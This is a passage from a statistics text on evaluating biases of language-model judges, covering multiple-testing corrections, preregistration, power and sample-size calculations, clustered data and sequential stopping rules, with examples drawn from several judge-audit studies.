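The family of tests corrected together should match the claims being made. Kotawala declares two possible families for a leaderboard before looking at any p-values. One compares neighbours in the ranking, and the other compares all pairs. With ten models, the first has nine tests and the second has 45, so the Bonferroni thresholds at an overall level of 0.05 are 0.0056 and 0.0011.

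With Benjamini–Hochberg, a larger family can also make the threshold more lenient. Suppose an experimenter adds six tests of cues already known to sway the judge, each with a p-value of 0.0001. The p-value of 0.045 from the example is now the eleventh smallest of twelve, so its threshold rises to 0.0458 and it becomes significant. Holm still rejects the same three of the original six, and Bonferroni rejects only one. A family for Benjamini–Hochberg should therefore not include tests whose outcome is certain in advance.

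Lukassen and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately to three families of tests: bias tests of the typed decision models, bias tests of the language-model judges, and comparisons between judges or prompt layouts. One comparison tests whether Clef follows a claimed majority more often than its base model, Qwen3.8-27B. Separate families make sense because the evidence of bias in typed decision models should not depend on how many language models the experimenters also tested.

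In this case the choice hardly matters. Besides the 81 significant results in 88 tests of typed decision models, there were 58 in 77 tests of language-model judges. The cut-offs were therefore about 0.046 and 0.038, and merging the families would have given about 0.042. With so many real effects, the correction is barely stricter than none. (Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.0006 in the larger family.)

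The 5% applies to the 81 significant results as a whole. The share of false positives could be higher among the weakest of them, or among those for one judge. Someone who only wants to know about Jev should treat Jev's tests as a separate family.

Permutation tests also need more shuffles when their p-values are corrected for multiple testing. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level cannot reject any null hypothesis in a family of more than 50 tests. The 10,000 shuffles in the re-run are enough for up to 500 tests.

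### An uncorrected rule for declaring a bias

Lukassen and colleagues correct their p-values for multiple testing, but not their rule for declaring a bias, which requires the whole 95% interval of the excess to lie above 5 points. A true excess of exactly 5 points would pass about 2.5% of the time, and a smaller one less often. Even if all 180 true excesses were 5 points, only four or five would pass by chance. Since 75 passed, most of the declared biases must be real.

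The claim that every judge has at least one bias is also safe, because the lowest of the fifteen intervals for emotional tone starts at 14 points, and no reasonable correction would widen it enough to reach 5 points.

Borderline verdicts are less secure. Perplexity Decider is classified as biased by response order, with an excess of 8 points and an interval from 5 to 10. A Bonferroni correction for its twelve tests would make the interval almost 50% wider. The lower end would fall to about 4 points, changing the verdict from "bias" to "unclear". Anyone choosing between judges based on one borderline verdict should use the wider interval.

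### Tests that share verdicts

Eight of the re-run's twelve tests use the open-ended questions and compare perturbed verdicts with the same set of original verdicts, so a fluke in an original verdict can affect all eight. Different judges' results are also correlated, because the judges tend to flip on the same prompts.

Correlation between a judge's tests leaves the expected number of false positives at nine but makes them cluster. In the extreme case where all twelve tests of a judge always agree, the 180 tests are equivalent to 15 independent ones. The chance of at least one false positive falls to 54%, but any false positive then appears in all twelve of that judge's tests. Several weakly significant biases found in one judge on the same items may therefore all come from a single chance result.

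Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any form of dependence, but they are too strict when the tests are strongly correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to be valid for independent tests and under certain kinds of positive dependence, which two-sided tests do not automatically satisfy. Its variant Benjamini–Yekutieli is valid under any dependence, but it divides the thresholds by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$. For six tests this is 2.45, and only the smallest of the six invented p-values would be rejected. The method therefore gives up a lot of power to guard against forms of dependence that may not occur.

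Permuting whole items accounts for the actual correlation among the tests. Suppose a judge scores each response without a cue and with each of twelve cues, which gives twelve differences per response. In each round, the sign-flip test randomly keeps or reverses all twelve signs of a response together, recalculates the twelve mean shifts, divides each by its standard error, and records only the largest absolute value. After thousands of rounds, the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima becomes the threshold for all twelve tests. With enough responses, this keeps the family-wise error rate near 5%. The threshold is about 2.86 standard errors if the twelve tests are independent, nearly the same as Bonferroni's, and falls to 1.96, as for a single test, if they are perfectly correlated.

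Sunkavalli used sign flips and a threshold of this kind, at the stricter 1% level, to test whether five model upgrades changed how severely a judge scored essays. The tests were correlated because the upgrades from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and from 4.5 to 4.6 both use Sonnet 4.5's scores. All five changes exceeded the threshold, and they ranged from 19 points out of 1,000 for Claude Opus to 133 for the second Sonnet upgrade.

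In the same audit, Sunkavalli compared 12 judges in 66 pairs and checked whether correcting for severity would change which judge of each pair agreed better with human scores. The order reversed in 16 pairs. But the largest reversal was 0.029 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, and in 5% of permutations the largest reversal exceeded 0.107. With this many comparisons, none of the 16 reversals is convincing, although the test was too weak to rule out small ones.

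### Choices made before reporting

A multiple-testing correction covers only the tests that the experimenter counts. Suppose a cue has no effect, and an experimenter tries five wordings of the judge's instructions but reports only the one with the smallest p-value. If the five tests were independent, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, but readers would see only one test.

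The re-run shows how much such choices can affect the results. A claimed majority changed 27% of Clef's verdicts in CALM's layout, 7% when the same text was in separate fields, and 4% with a separate question for each criterion. Lukassen and colleagues report all three layouts, but a less careful study could have published only one of them. Raising the margin from 5 to 10 points also reduces the number of typed decision models counted as having an order bias from eight to five.

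Comparing subgroups also adds uncounted tests. CALM's judges reacted most to the notes about women and refugees, but with six groups, one or two will show the largest reactions by chance even if all six have the same effect. In the re-run, the median robustness rate of the typed decision models was between 94% and 96% for every group.

A stricter p-value threshold does not stop an experimenter who wants to show that a judge is fair from dropping the wordings that make it look biased. The remedy for both problems is *preregistration*, in which the experimenter records the analysis plan before collecting the data. The plan should specify the cues and all their versions, the prompt, the items and subgroups, the metric, the margin, the family of tests and the treatment of invalid answers.

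Sunkavalli wrote such a plan for the audit of essay-scoring judges. It fixed the hypotheses, the rules for deciding them, the reasons for excluding data and the statistical methods. Sunkavalli amended the plan once after an outside review, having seen a pilot with 30 essays but not yet computed any statistic on the main data. The results for the confirmatory hypotheses were mixed.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
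|---|---|
| Judges differ substantially in severity | supported |
| A judge's scores are repeatable | supported |
| Judges are as accurate as a second human rater | not supported |
| Correcting for severity changes the ranking of judges | no reversal beyond chance |
| Upgrades change severity but not agreement with humans | refuted |
| Overall impressions colour judges' sub-scores more than humans' | narrow pass, reversed by a later check |

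Without a plan, the four hypotheses that failed or became doubtful could easily have disappeared from the paper. But the plan had gaps. It did not specify how many of the four sets of English essays a judge had to match the human raters on. The best judge matched them on one, which Sunkavalli counted as a failure under the stricter reading. For the last hypothesis, the plan set a margin but no exact rule for passing. The average across the twelve judges cleared the margin by 0.016, but only five judges cleared it individually.

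In the later check, which compared judges and humans on the same essays and sub-scores, no judge was more impressionable than the more impressionable of the two human raters. Sunkavalli admits that a clear failure of the hypothesis might not have prompted this check. Even when an author has good reasons to doubt a result, it still gets more scrutiny than a result the author expects.

The evidence that the plan came before the data is also imperfect. Sunkavalli kept the plan in a private record and uploaded it to the Open Science Framework, a public archive, only after collecting the data. A digital fingerprint shows that the uploaded file matches the one in the record, but no independent party confirms the date. Registering the plan publicly before the first request would have provided that confirmation.

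### Why the largest bias is exaggerated

Even a planned analysis overstates the largest biases it finds. Suppose twelve biases all have a true size of 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The largest estimate will be about 8.3 points on average, because selecting the largest favours estimates with upward errors.

Reporting only significant results has the same effect. If a bias is truly 2 points and the standard error is 2, an estimate has to reach 3.9 points to be significant. The significant estimates average about 5 points, two and a half times the true bias. Correcting for multiple tests makes this exaggeration worse because it raises the threshold, to 5.7 points with Bonferroni's correction for twelve tests.

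Another problem with the gap between the most and least severe judge is that it tends to grow with the number of judges, even if every estimate is exact. On one set of essays in the audit, the gap among eleven judges was 33% of the scale, nearly 50 times the gap between two human raters. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, which do not grow systematically with the number of judges, and found a ratio of about 15.

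Testing the most striking bias again on new items gives an estimate without the exaggeration. *Partial pooling* reduces the exaggeration without new data. It treats the true biases as draws from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, which a mixed model estimates from all the results together. An estimate $b$ with standard error $s$ then moves towards the mean:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(b - \mu).$$

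In a made-up example, the biases average 5 points with a standard deviation of 3, and one judge's estimated bias is 12 points. If that estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the pooled estimate is 9.8. If the standard error is 4, the pooled estimate is 7.5, because a noisier estimate gets less weight.

The result depends on which biases the statistical model pools. Lukassen and colleagues fitted a mixed model to the probability shifts of their eight typed decision models on individual prompts. Differences between tests explained 25% of the variance, differences between the tested models only 1.4%, and combinations of the two another 6%. They did not compute pooled estimates, but these shares suggest that a noisy estimate of one model's reaction to emotional tone should move towards the other models' reactions to the same cue, not towards that model's average over all cues.

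The 1.4% may be too low for typed decision models in general, because five of the eight come from the same family of language models. Partial pooling can also hide a real difference, such as Solar Decide's preference for the first response. It would move Solar Decide's estimate towards the others, though probably not far, since the order test has 439 items. With 30 items, pooling could make Solar Decide's order bias look much smaller than it is.

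## How many items and repeats are needed

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect has a particular size. Experimenters usually aim for 80%, so they miss a real effect of that size one time in five. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest effect that the test can detect with that power from a given number of items. The effect size to use in planning a study is the smallest one of interest, because a study that can detect it can also detect anything larger.

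### The sample size for McNemar's test

For paired verdicts, the number of items depends on the discordant share $\psi$, which is the share of items whose two verdicts differ, and on the net shift $\delta$. The usual formula comes from a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor, and the online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses it:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

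At the 5% level, an estimate must be at least $z_{1-\alpha/2} = 1.96$ standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true shift were exactly that far from zero, the estimate would fall short half of the time. Adding $z_{1-\beta} = 0.84$ standard errors raises the chance of a significant result to 80%. The square roots are the standard deviations of one item's contribution (+1, 0 or −1), the first for a net shift of zero and the second for a net shift of $\delta$. Halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples the number of items needed, because the denominator is $\delta^2$.

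The invented judge with the fake citation has a discordant share of 14% and a net shift of 8 points, which requires about 170 items. A weaker cue that moves 6% of verdicts towards the cued response and 3% away from it requires about 780. A Bonferroni correction for several tests replaces 1.96 with a larger number:

| Discordant share | Net shift | One test | 12 tests | 180 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
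| 14% | 8 points | 170 | 300 | 430 |
| 9% | 3 points | 780 | 1,370 | 2,000 |

Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg need fewer items than Bonferroni, but how many fewer depends on the other p-values, so the Bonferroni number is safe for planning.

The number of items needed depends on both the net shift and the discordant share, which is the share of items whose verdict differs with and without the cue. Suppose a judge picks the cued response on 50% of items without the cue and on 58% with it. If every changed verdict moves towards the cued response, the discordant share is 8% and the experiment needs 96 items. If an item's verdict with the cue is independent of its verdict without it, the discordant share is 50% and the experiment needs 611. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives these two cases as bounds for paired medical tests. Judge noise raises the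 discordant share, so a noisy judge needs more items for the same bias.

The formula is for the approximate form of McNemar's test, and the exact form needs noticeably more pairs. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and needs at most three more pairs than the approximate test.

Showing that a bias exceeds a margin takes many more items than showing that it exists. For the invented judge, a study needs about 1,170 items to have 80% power to put the lower end of the 95% interval above a 5-point margin, because the test has to distinguish a bias of 8 points from one of 5. Showing that a bias is smaller than 5 points can take fewer items. If the cue has no effect and noise makes 6% of the items discordant, an equivalence test needs about 210 items for a 5-point margin and about 1,280 for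 a 2-point margin.

### A shortcut that halves the sample size

Kotawala applies these calculations to leaderboards, where two language models answer the same questions. He or she divides the number of questions in the benchmark by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small for that gap. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less but none with a gap above 5 points.

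A result can be significant even when the ratio of questions used to questions needed is well below 1. The comparison with p = 0.049 used 10,042 questions but needed 20,255. If the observed gap were the true one, a repeat of the same size would be significant only about half the time.

Kotawala also warns about the shortcut of taking the sample size from a calculator for two unpaired groups and multiplying it by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this can give 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

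The missing factor of two comes from the variance. One model's result on a question has variance $p(1-p)$. The difference between two models with similar accuracy has variance

$$p(1-p) + p(1-p) - 2\rho\,p(1-p) = 2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p).$$

The shortcut gives the wrong sample size when the starting number includes the variance of only one model. Multiplying by $1-\rho$ accounts for the pairing but does not add the second model's variance. The error is close to a factor of two when the gap is small, which is also when it can change the conclusion. The mistake can be spotted in the unpaired number, which should be about 1,470 per group in this example. A figure of about 736 leaves out one of the variances.

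Ignoring the pairing leads to an overestimate of how many questions are needed. On the 40 comparisons, an unpaired formula required about twice as many questions as the paired one at the median.

Kotawala tested the paired formula by drawing samples of the size it prescribed from real leaderboard data, 1,000 times for each of three comparisons. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples. With 20% fewer questions, this fell to 69% to 72%.

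### What published designs can detect

With one version per item, the 95% interval around a flip rate $f$ measured on $n$ items extends about $1.96\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$ in each direction. For a flip rate of 20%, this gives the following precision.

| Design | Items | Half-width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | 29 | 14.6 |
| Lukassen and colleagues, fake citations | 150 | 6.4 |
| Weng and colleagues, most judges | 200 | 5.5 |
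| Lukassen and colleagues, swapped order | 439 | 3.7 |
| Lukassen and colleagues, padding | 500 | 3.5 |

With 150 items, a flip rate of 20% is hard to distinguish from one of 15% or 25%. This is one reason many results in the re-run of CALM remain "unclear" at a margin of 5 points.

A sign test on 29 questions is significant only if at least 21 fall on one side, since 20 gives a p-value of 0.061. The test has 80% power only if the judge favours the same side on about 77% of all such questions. The 50 trials per question in Yagubyan's study establish which side the judge favours on each question, but they cannot make up for the small number of questions.

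Unusually, Weng and colleagues state their statistical power in advance. They calculate that 300 items from one benchmark give more than 85% power to show that the excess is above zero if it is truly 5 points, and that 200 items from another give 80% power if it is truly 7 points. Their threshold for practical importance is also 5 points, so if the true excess were exactly 5, the estimate would fall below the threshold about half of the time. Ambiguous cases make up 50% of their sample, compared with about 10% of the benchmark it comes from. This helps with analysing ambiguous cases separately, but they would need to be weighted down to estimate an overall flip rate for the benchmark.

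### More items or more repeats

With a fixed budget, an experimenter can judge many items once or fewer items several times. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the cue's true effect between items, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance of a single call. With $n$ items and $r$ calls per condition, the variance of the mean shift is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{r}\right).$$

The second term has a factor of 2 because both conditions have noise. More items reduce both terms, while more repeats reduce only the second. If the only limit is a budget of $N$ calls, then $n = N/(2r)$ and the variance becomes $2(r\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2)/N$. This is smallest at $r = 1$, so one call per condition on as many items as possible gives the most precise estimate of the mean shift.

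Items are not always free, because someone may have to write them or check that the cue changed nothing else. If an item costs $c_0$ and a call costs $c_1$, the total cost is $n(c_0 + 2rc_1)$. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0\,\sigma^2}{c_1\,\tau^2}}.$$

In the earlier invented example with scores, the noise variance of one score was about 0.405 and the variance of the cue's effect was 0.63. If checking an item costs 25 cents and a call costs 1 cent, the best number of repeats is $\sqrt{25 \times 0.405/0.63} \approx 4$. A budget of $100 buys the following.

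| Calls per condition | Items at 25 cents each | Standard error (points) | Items if free | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 0.062 | 5,000 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.052 | 1,250 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 175 | 0.062 | 312 | 0.047 |

The exact number matters little. Two or eight calls per condition would give a standard error of 0.055, almost as good as four.

For verdicts, the average noise variance of one call is half the repeat flip rate. The variance of the effect is the two-repeat value minus the square of the net shift. For the invented judge, these variances are 0.034 and 0.066, so a second call per condition is worthwhile only when an item costs more than about four calls.

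Repeats become more attractive when the items run out. With the 400 invented items, the standard error of the net shift is 1.83 points for single calls and would fall to 1.29 with unlimited repeats. The rest is uncertainty about how the cue would affect other items. (It disappears if the claim is only about these 400.)

Varying the prompt's wording is another use for spare calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the available calls among items, prompt wordings and identical repeats. In a test on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, a pilot of 30 items suggested that differences between items caused about 80% of the variance, so the method used the remaining 170 items before adding wordings. This roughly halved the error. A strategy that only added items stopped improving once it had used them all.

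The calls need not be spread evenly across items. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes sending each new call to the item with the largest ratio of noise variance to calls so far. An item on which the judge is evenly split would get nearly three times as many calls as one on which it gives the same verdict 90% of the time. This makes sense if the experimenter needs a reliable score for every item. To estimate the average over items, the experimenter should instead make the number of calls proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which gives a ratio of 1.7 in this example.

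*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also uses the repeats to narrow the interval. If repeated runs of the same task rarely disagree, its method can bound the error more tightly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by 30.6% at the median, with the same budget of 1,100 outputs. The experiment measured how well models write code, and the gain would probably be smaller for a noisy judge.

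### Why some repeats are still necessary

One call per condition is enough to estimate the net shift, but estimating the excess of flips over noise requires at least one repeat of the original prompt. The repeat adds few requests when each item has many versions. Lukassen and colleagues sent 972 original prompts a second time, which increased the number of requests by about 7%.

Repeating only a small subset of the items usually saves too little work to justify the lost precision. A repeat flip rate of 6% has an interval of about ±2.3 points with 400 items and ±4.7 with 100. Because this rate is subtracted to get the excess, its uncertainty would carry over in full, even if the experimenter had tested the cue on thousands of items. The twelve identity notes on each item in the re-run do not reduce this uncertainty either, because all twelve share one repeat.

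### Majority voting measures a different judge

Yagubyan suggests repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict. For a benchmark of 100 questions, the expected number of wrong outcomes is about 14 with one trial per question, 10 with three, 5 with 11 and 3 with 20. "Wrong" here means different from the majority of all 50 trials, so the improvement is in repeatability and not necessarily in accuracy. These figures are averages, and questions on which the judge's verdicts are closely split need more trials. If the judge is evenly split, no number of trials will settle the question. On the 15 least stable questions, 15 trials were enough for 90% agreement with the reference verdict, but even 50 were not enough for 95%.

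Voting also changes the bias that the experiment measures. A majority vote pushes probabilities away from 50%, which magnifies some effects and hides others.

| Probability of choosing the cued response, without and with the cue | Shift for one call | Shift for a majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 20 points | 51 points |
| 80% to 95% | 15 points | 1 point |

Both columns are correct, but they describe different judges. If a leaderboard uses the majority of 11 calls, the bias test should too. If it uses single calls, a test with majority votes could overlook a bias that affects the leaderboard or exaggerate one that hardly affects it. *Averaging* repeated verdicts avoids this problem, because the share of calls that favour the cued response still estimates the probability that a single call favours it.

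### Clustered data and the design effect

Prompts made from the same item usually carry less information than prompts from separate items. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the variance of an average:

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per item and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same item. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

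The re-run's test of identity notes has 5,268 prompts from 439 items, or 12 per item. With an illustrative within-item correlation of 0.4, the design effect is $1 + 11 \times 0.4 = 5.4$, so the prompts carry as much information as about 980 independent ones. The interval around a 20% flip rate is then about ±2.5 points, whereas treating all prompts as independent would give ±1.1. Adding more notes per item would help little, because the equivalent number of independent prompts could never exceed $439/0.4$, or about 1,100.

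The correlation can be much higher. For Perplexity Decider and fake citations on the better response, resampling whole items widened the interval from about 9 points to 15. That implies a design effect of about 2.8 and, with three citations per item, a correlation of roughly 0.9. For emotional tone, the correlation was close to zero. A pilot should therefore estimate the correlation for each cue.

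Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into its 14 subjects, which average about 859 questions each. The relevant correlation is between the *differences* in the two models' results on questions in the same subject. Its median over nine comparisons was only 0.001, but that still produced a design effect of 1.9. In one comparison the correlation was 0.036, which raised the required number of questions from about 430 to 13,600, more than the benchmark contains.

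This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set, so whether it is appropriate depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these 14, in their current proportions, then the differences between subjects are not sampling error and the smaller number is enough. The same applies to cues. Testing three invented citations gives little evidence about citations in general, however many items they appear on.

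### Several steps from one trajectory

Judges increasingly assess *trajectories*, which are records of an AI agent's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a search engine, and the results. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a benchmark that takes a good response or trajectory and damages it, so the original is better by construction. It defines nine kinds of damage for trajectories, including a wrong argument in a tool call, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a missing step and an early end. Another kind, repeating steps to lengthen the trajectory, tests for length bias. KC defines the trajectory tests but reports results only for ordinary text.

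The text results show that a large number of calls can contain few independent observations. A small open model judged 200 prompts in each of four languages, but the 200 came from only 10 responses, each damaged in five ways at two levels of severity and shown in both orders. If the correlation between prompts from the same response were 0.4, the 200 would carry as much information as about 23 independent prompts. The 66% accuracy in Swahili would then have an interval of roughly ±19 points instead of ±7, and the difference from Hindi's 83.5% would no longer be convincing. KC acknowledges that the sample is too small for stable estimates.

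Trajectories offer even more ways to multiply observations, such as making nine damaged versions of each one or asking the judge to assess every step. Suppose 50 trajectories have 20 steps each and the correlation between steps within a trajectory is 0.3. The design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 steps give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The correlation is plausible because all the steps in a trajectory share a task, and a judge that has misunderstood the task may misjudge many of them. Later steps also contain the earlier ones as context, so a cue added at step 5 can still affect the verdict on step 15.

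The bootstrap should resample whole trajectories, or whole tasks if several trajectories attempt the same task. Averaging over steps gives longer trajectories more weight. Calculating a flip rate for each trajectory and then averaging these rates gives every trajectory the same weight.

### Planning with a pilot and a simulation

The discordant share, the noise and the correlations are rarely known in advance, but a pilot of perhaps 50 items, with two calls per condition, gives rough estimates of them. The effect size in the sample-size calculation should still be the smallest effect of interest, because the pilot's estimate of the bias is too uncertain to plan with. That estimate will also tend to be exaggerated if the experimenter continues only when the pilot looks promising.

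The discordant share from a pilot is also uncertain. Seven discordant pairs among 50 items give an estimate of 14%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 26%. To detect a net shift of 5 points, the main study would need about 440 items if the true share is 14%, 220 if it is 7% and 810 if it is 26%.

One solution is to count the discordant pairs during the study, without looking at their direction, and update the sample size accordingly. McNemar's test remains valid because, if the cue has no net effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way regardless of how many there are. Their number therefore doesn't indicate which direction will be more common.

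For a simple design, the formula is enough. For designs with several versions per item, clusters or a permutation test, simulation is easier:

1. Draw items at random from the pilot, with replacement and with all of their verdicts, until the sample has the planned size.
2. Adjust the verdicts so that the true bias equals the smallest effect of interest. With 14% discordant pairs and a net shift of 5 points, for example, 9.5% of items should move towards the cue and 4.5% away from it.
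3. Run the planned test, including any correction for multiple tests.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the result is significant.

Power is the share of simulated experiments in which the test detects the effect. If it is below 80%, the experimenter increases the number of items and reruns the simulation. Running the same simulation with no effect checks that the test gives false positives only about 5% of the time.

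### Stopping early

Checking the results along the way and stopping once they are significant, to save money on calls, produces too many false positives with an ordinary test. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 14%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their guarantee holds only for a number of queries fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of wider intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the experimenter can stop at any point.

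The corresponding test uses an *e-process*, which works like a gambler's capital. Start with 1 and bet on the direction of each discordant pair. For example, multiply the capital by 1.5 if the verdict moves towards the cued response and by 0.5 if it moves away. After $b$ moves towards it and $c$ away, the capital is

$$E = 1.5^{\,b} \times 0.5^{\,c}.$$

If the cue has no net effect, both directions are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting capital. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis once $E$ reaches 20, which keeps the false-positive rate to at most 5% however often the experimenter checks the results. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule for any significance level $\alpha$, rejecting at $1/\alpha$. In the invented data set, 44 moves towards the citation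 and 12 away give a capital of about 13,700.

This bet only detects shifts towards the cue. Kotawala spreads the starting capital over 98 bets of different sizes in both directions. In simulations of two comparisons, this sequential test needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a test with a fixed number of questions. These ratios overstate how many extra questions sequential testing requires, because the fixed test had 80% power, while the sequential test detected the effect in 97% to 100% of the simulations. A fixed test needs about 1.9 times as many questions for 97% power as for 80%.

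Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution to give a posterior distribution for the bias. The posterior doesn't depend on when the experimenter decided to stop, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives this as a main reason to use these methods. The false positive rate can still depend on the stopping rule, so anyone who needs to control that rate should check the rule by simulation.

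*Knowing When to Stop* also describes stopping once the interval is narrow enough. This suits a study that aims to estimate a bias, because it favours a large or small result less directly than stopping at significance does. But if the first 20 items produce no flips, a simple interval has zero width and the study would stop there. A minimum number of items, or a confidence sequence, prevents this.

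All these methods assume that the items come from a well-defined population and that the judge's behaviour stays the same during the study. Sending the items in random order prevents a run of easy ones at the start from deciding the result, but it does not make related observations independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, has related examples within each episode, so it bases its valid sequential test on one score per episode. For agents, this means placing one bet per trajectory rather than one per step.
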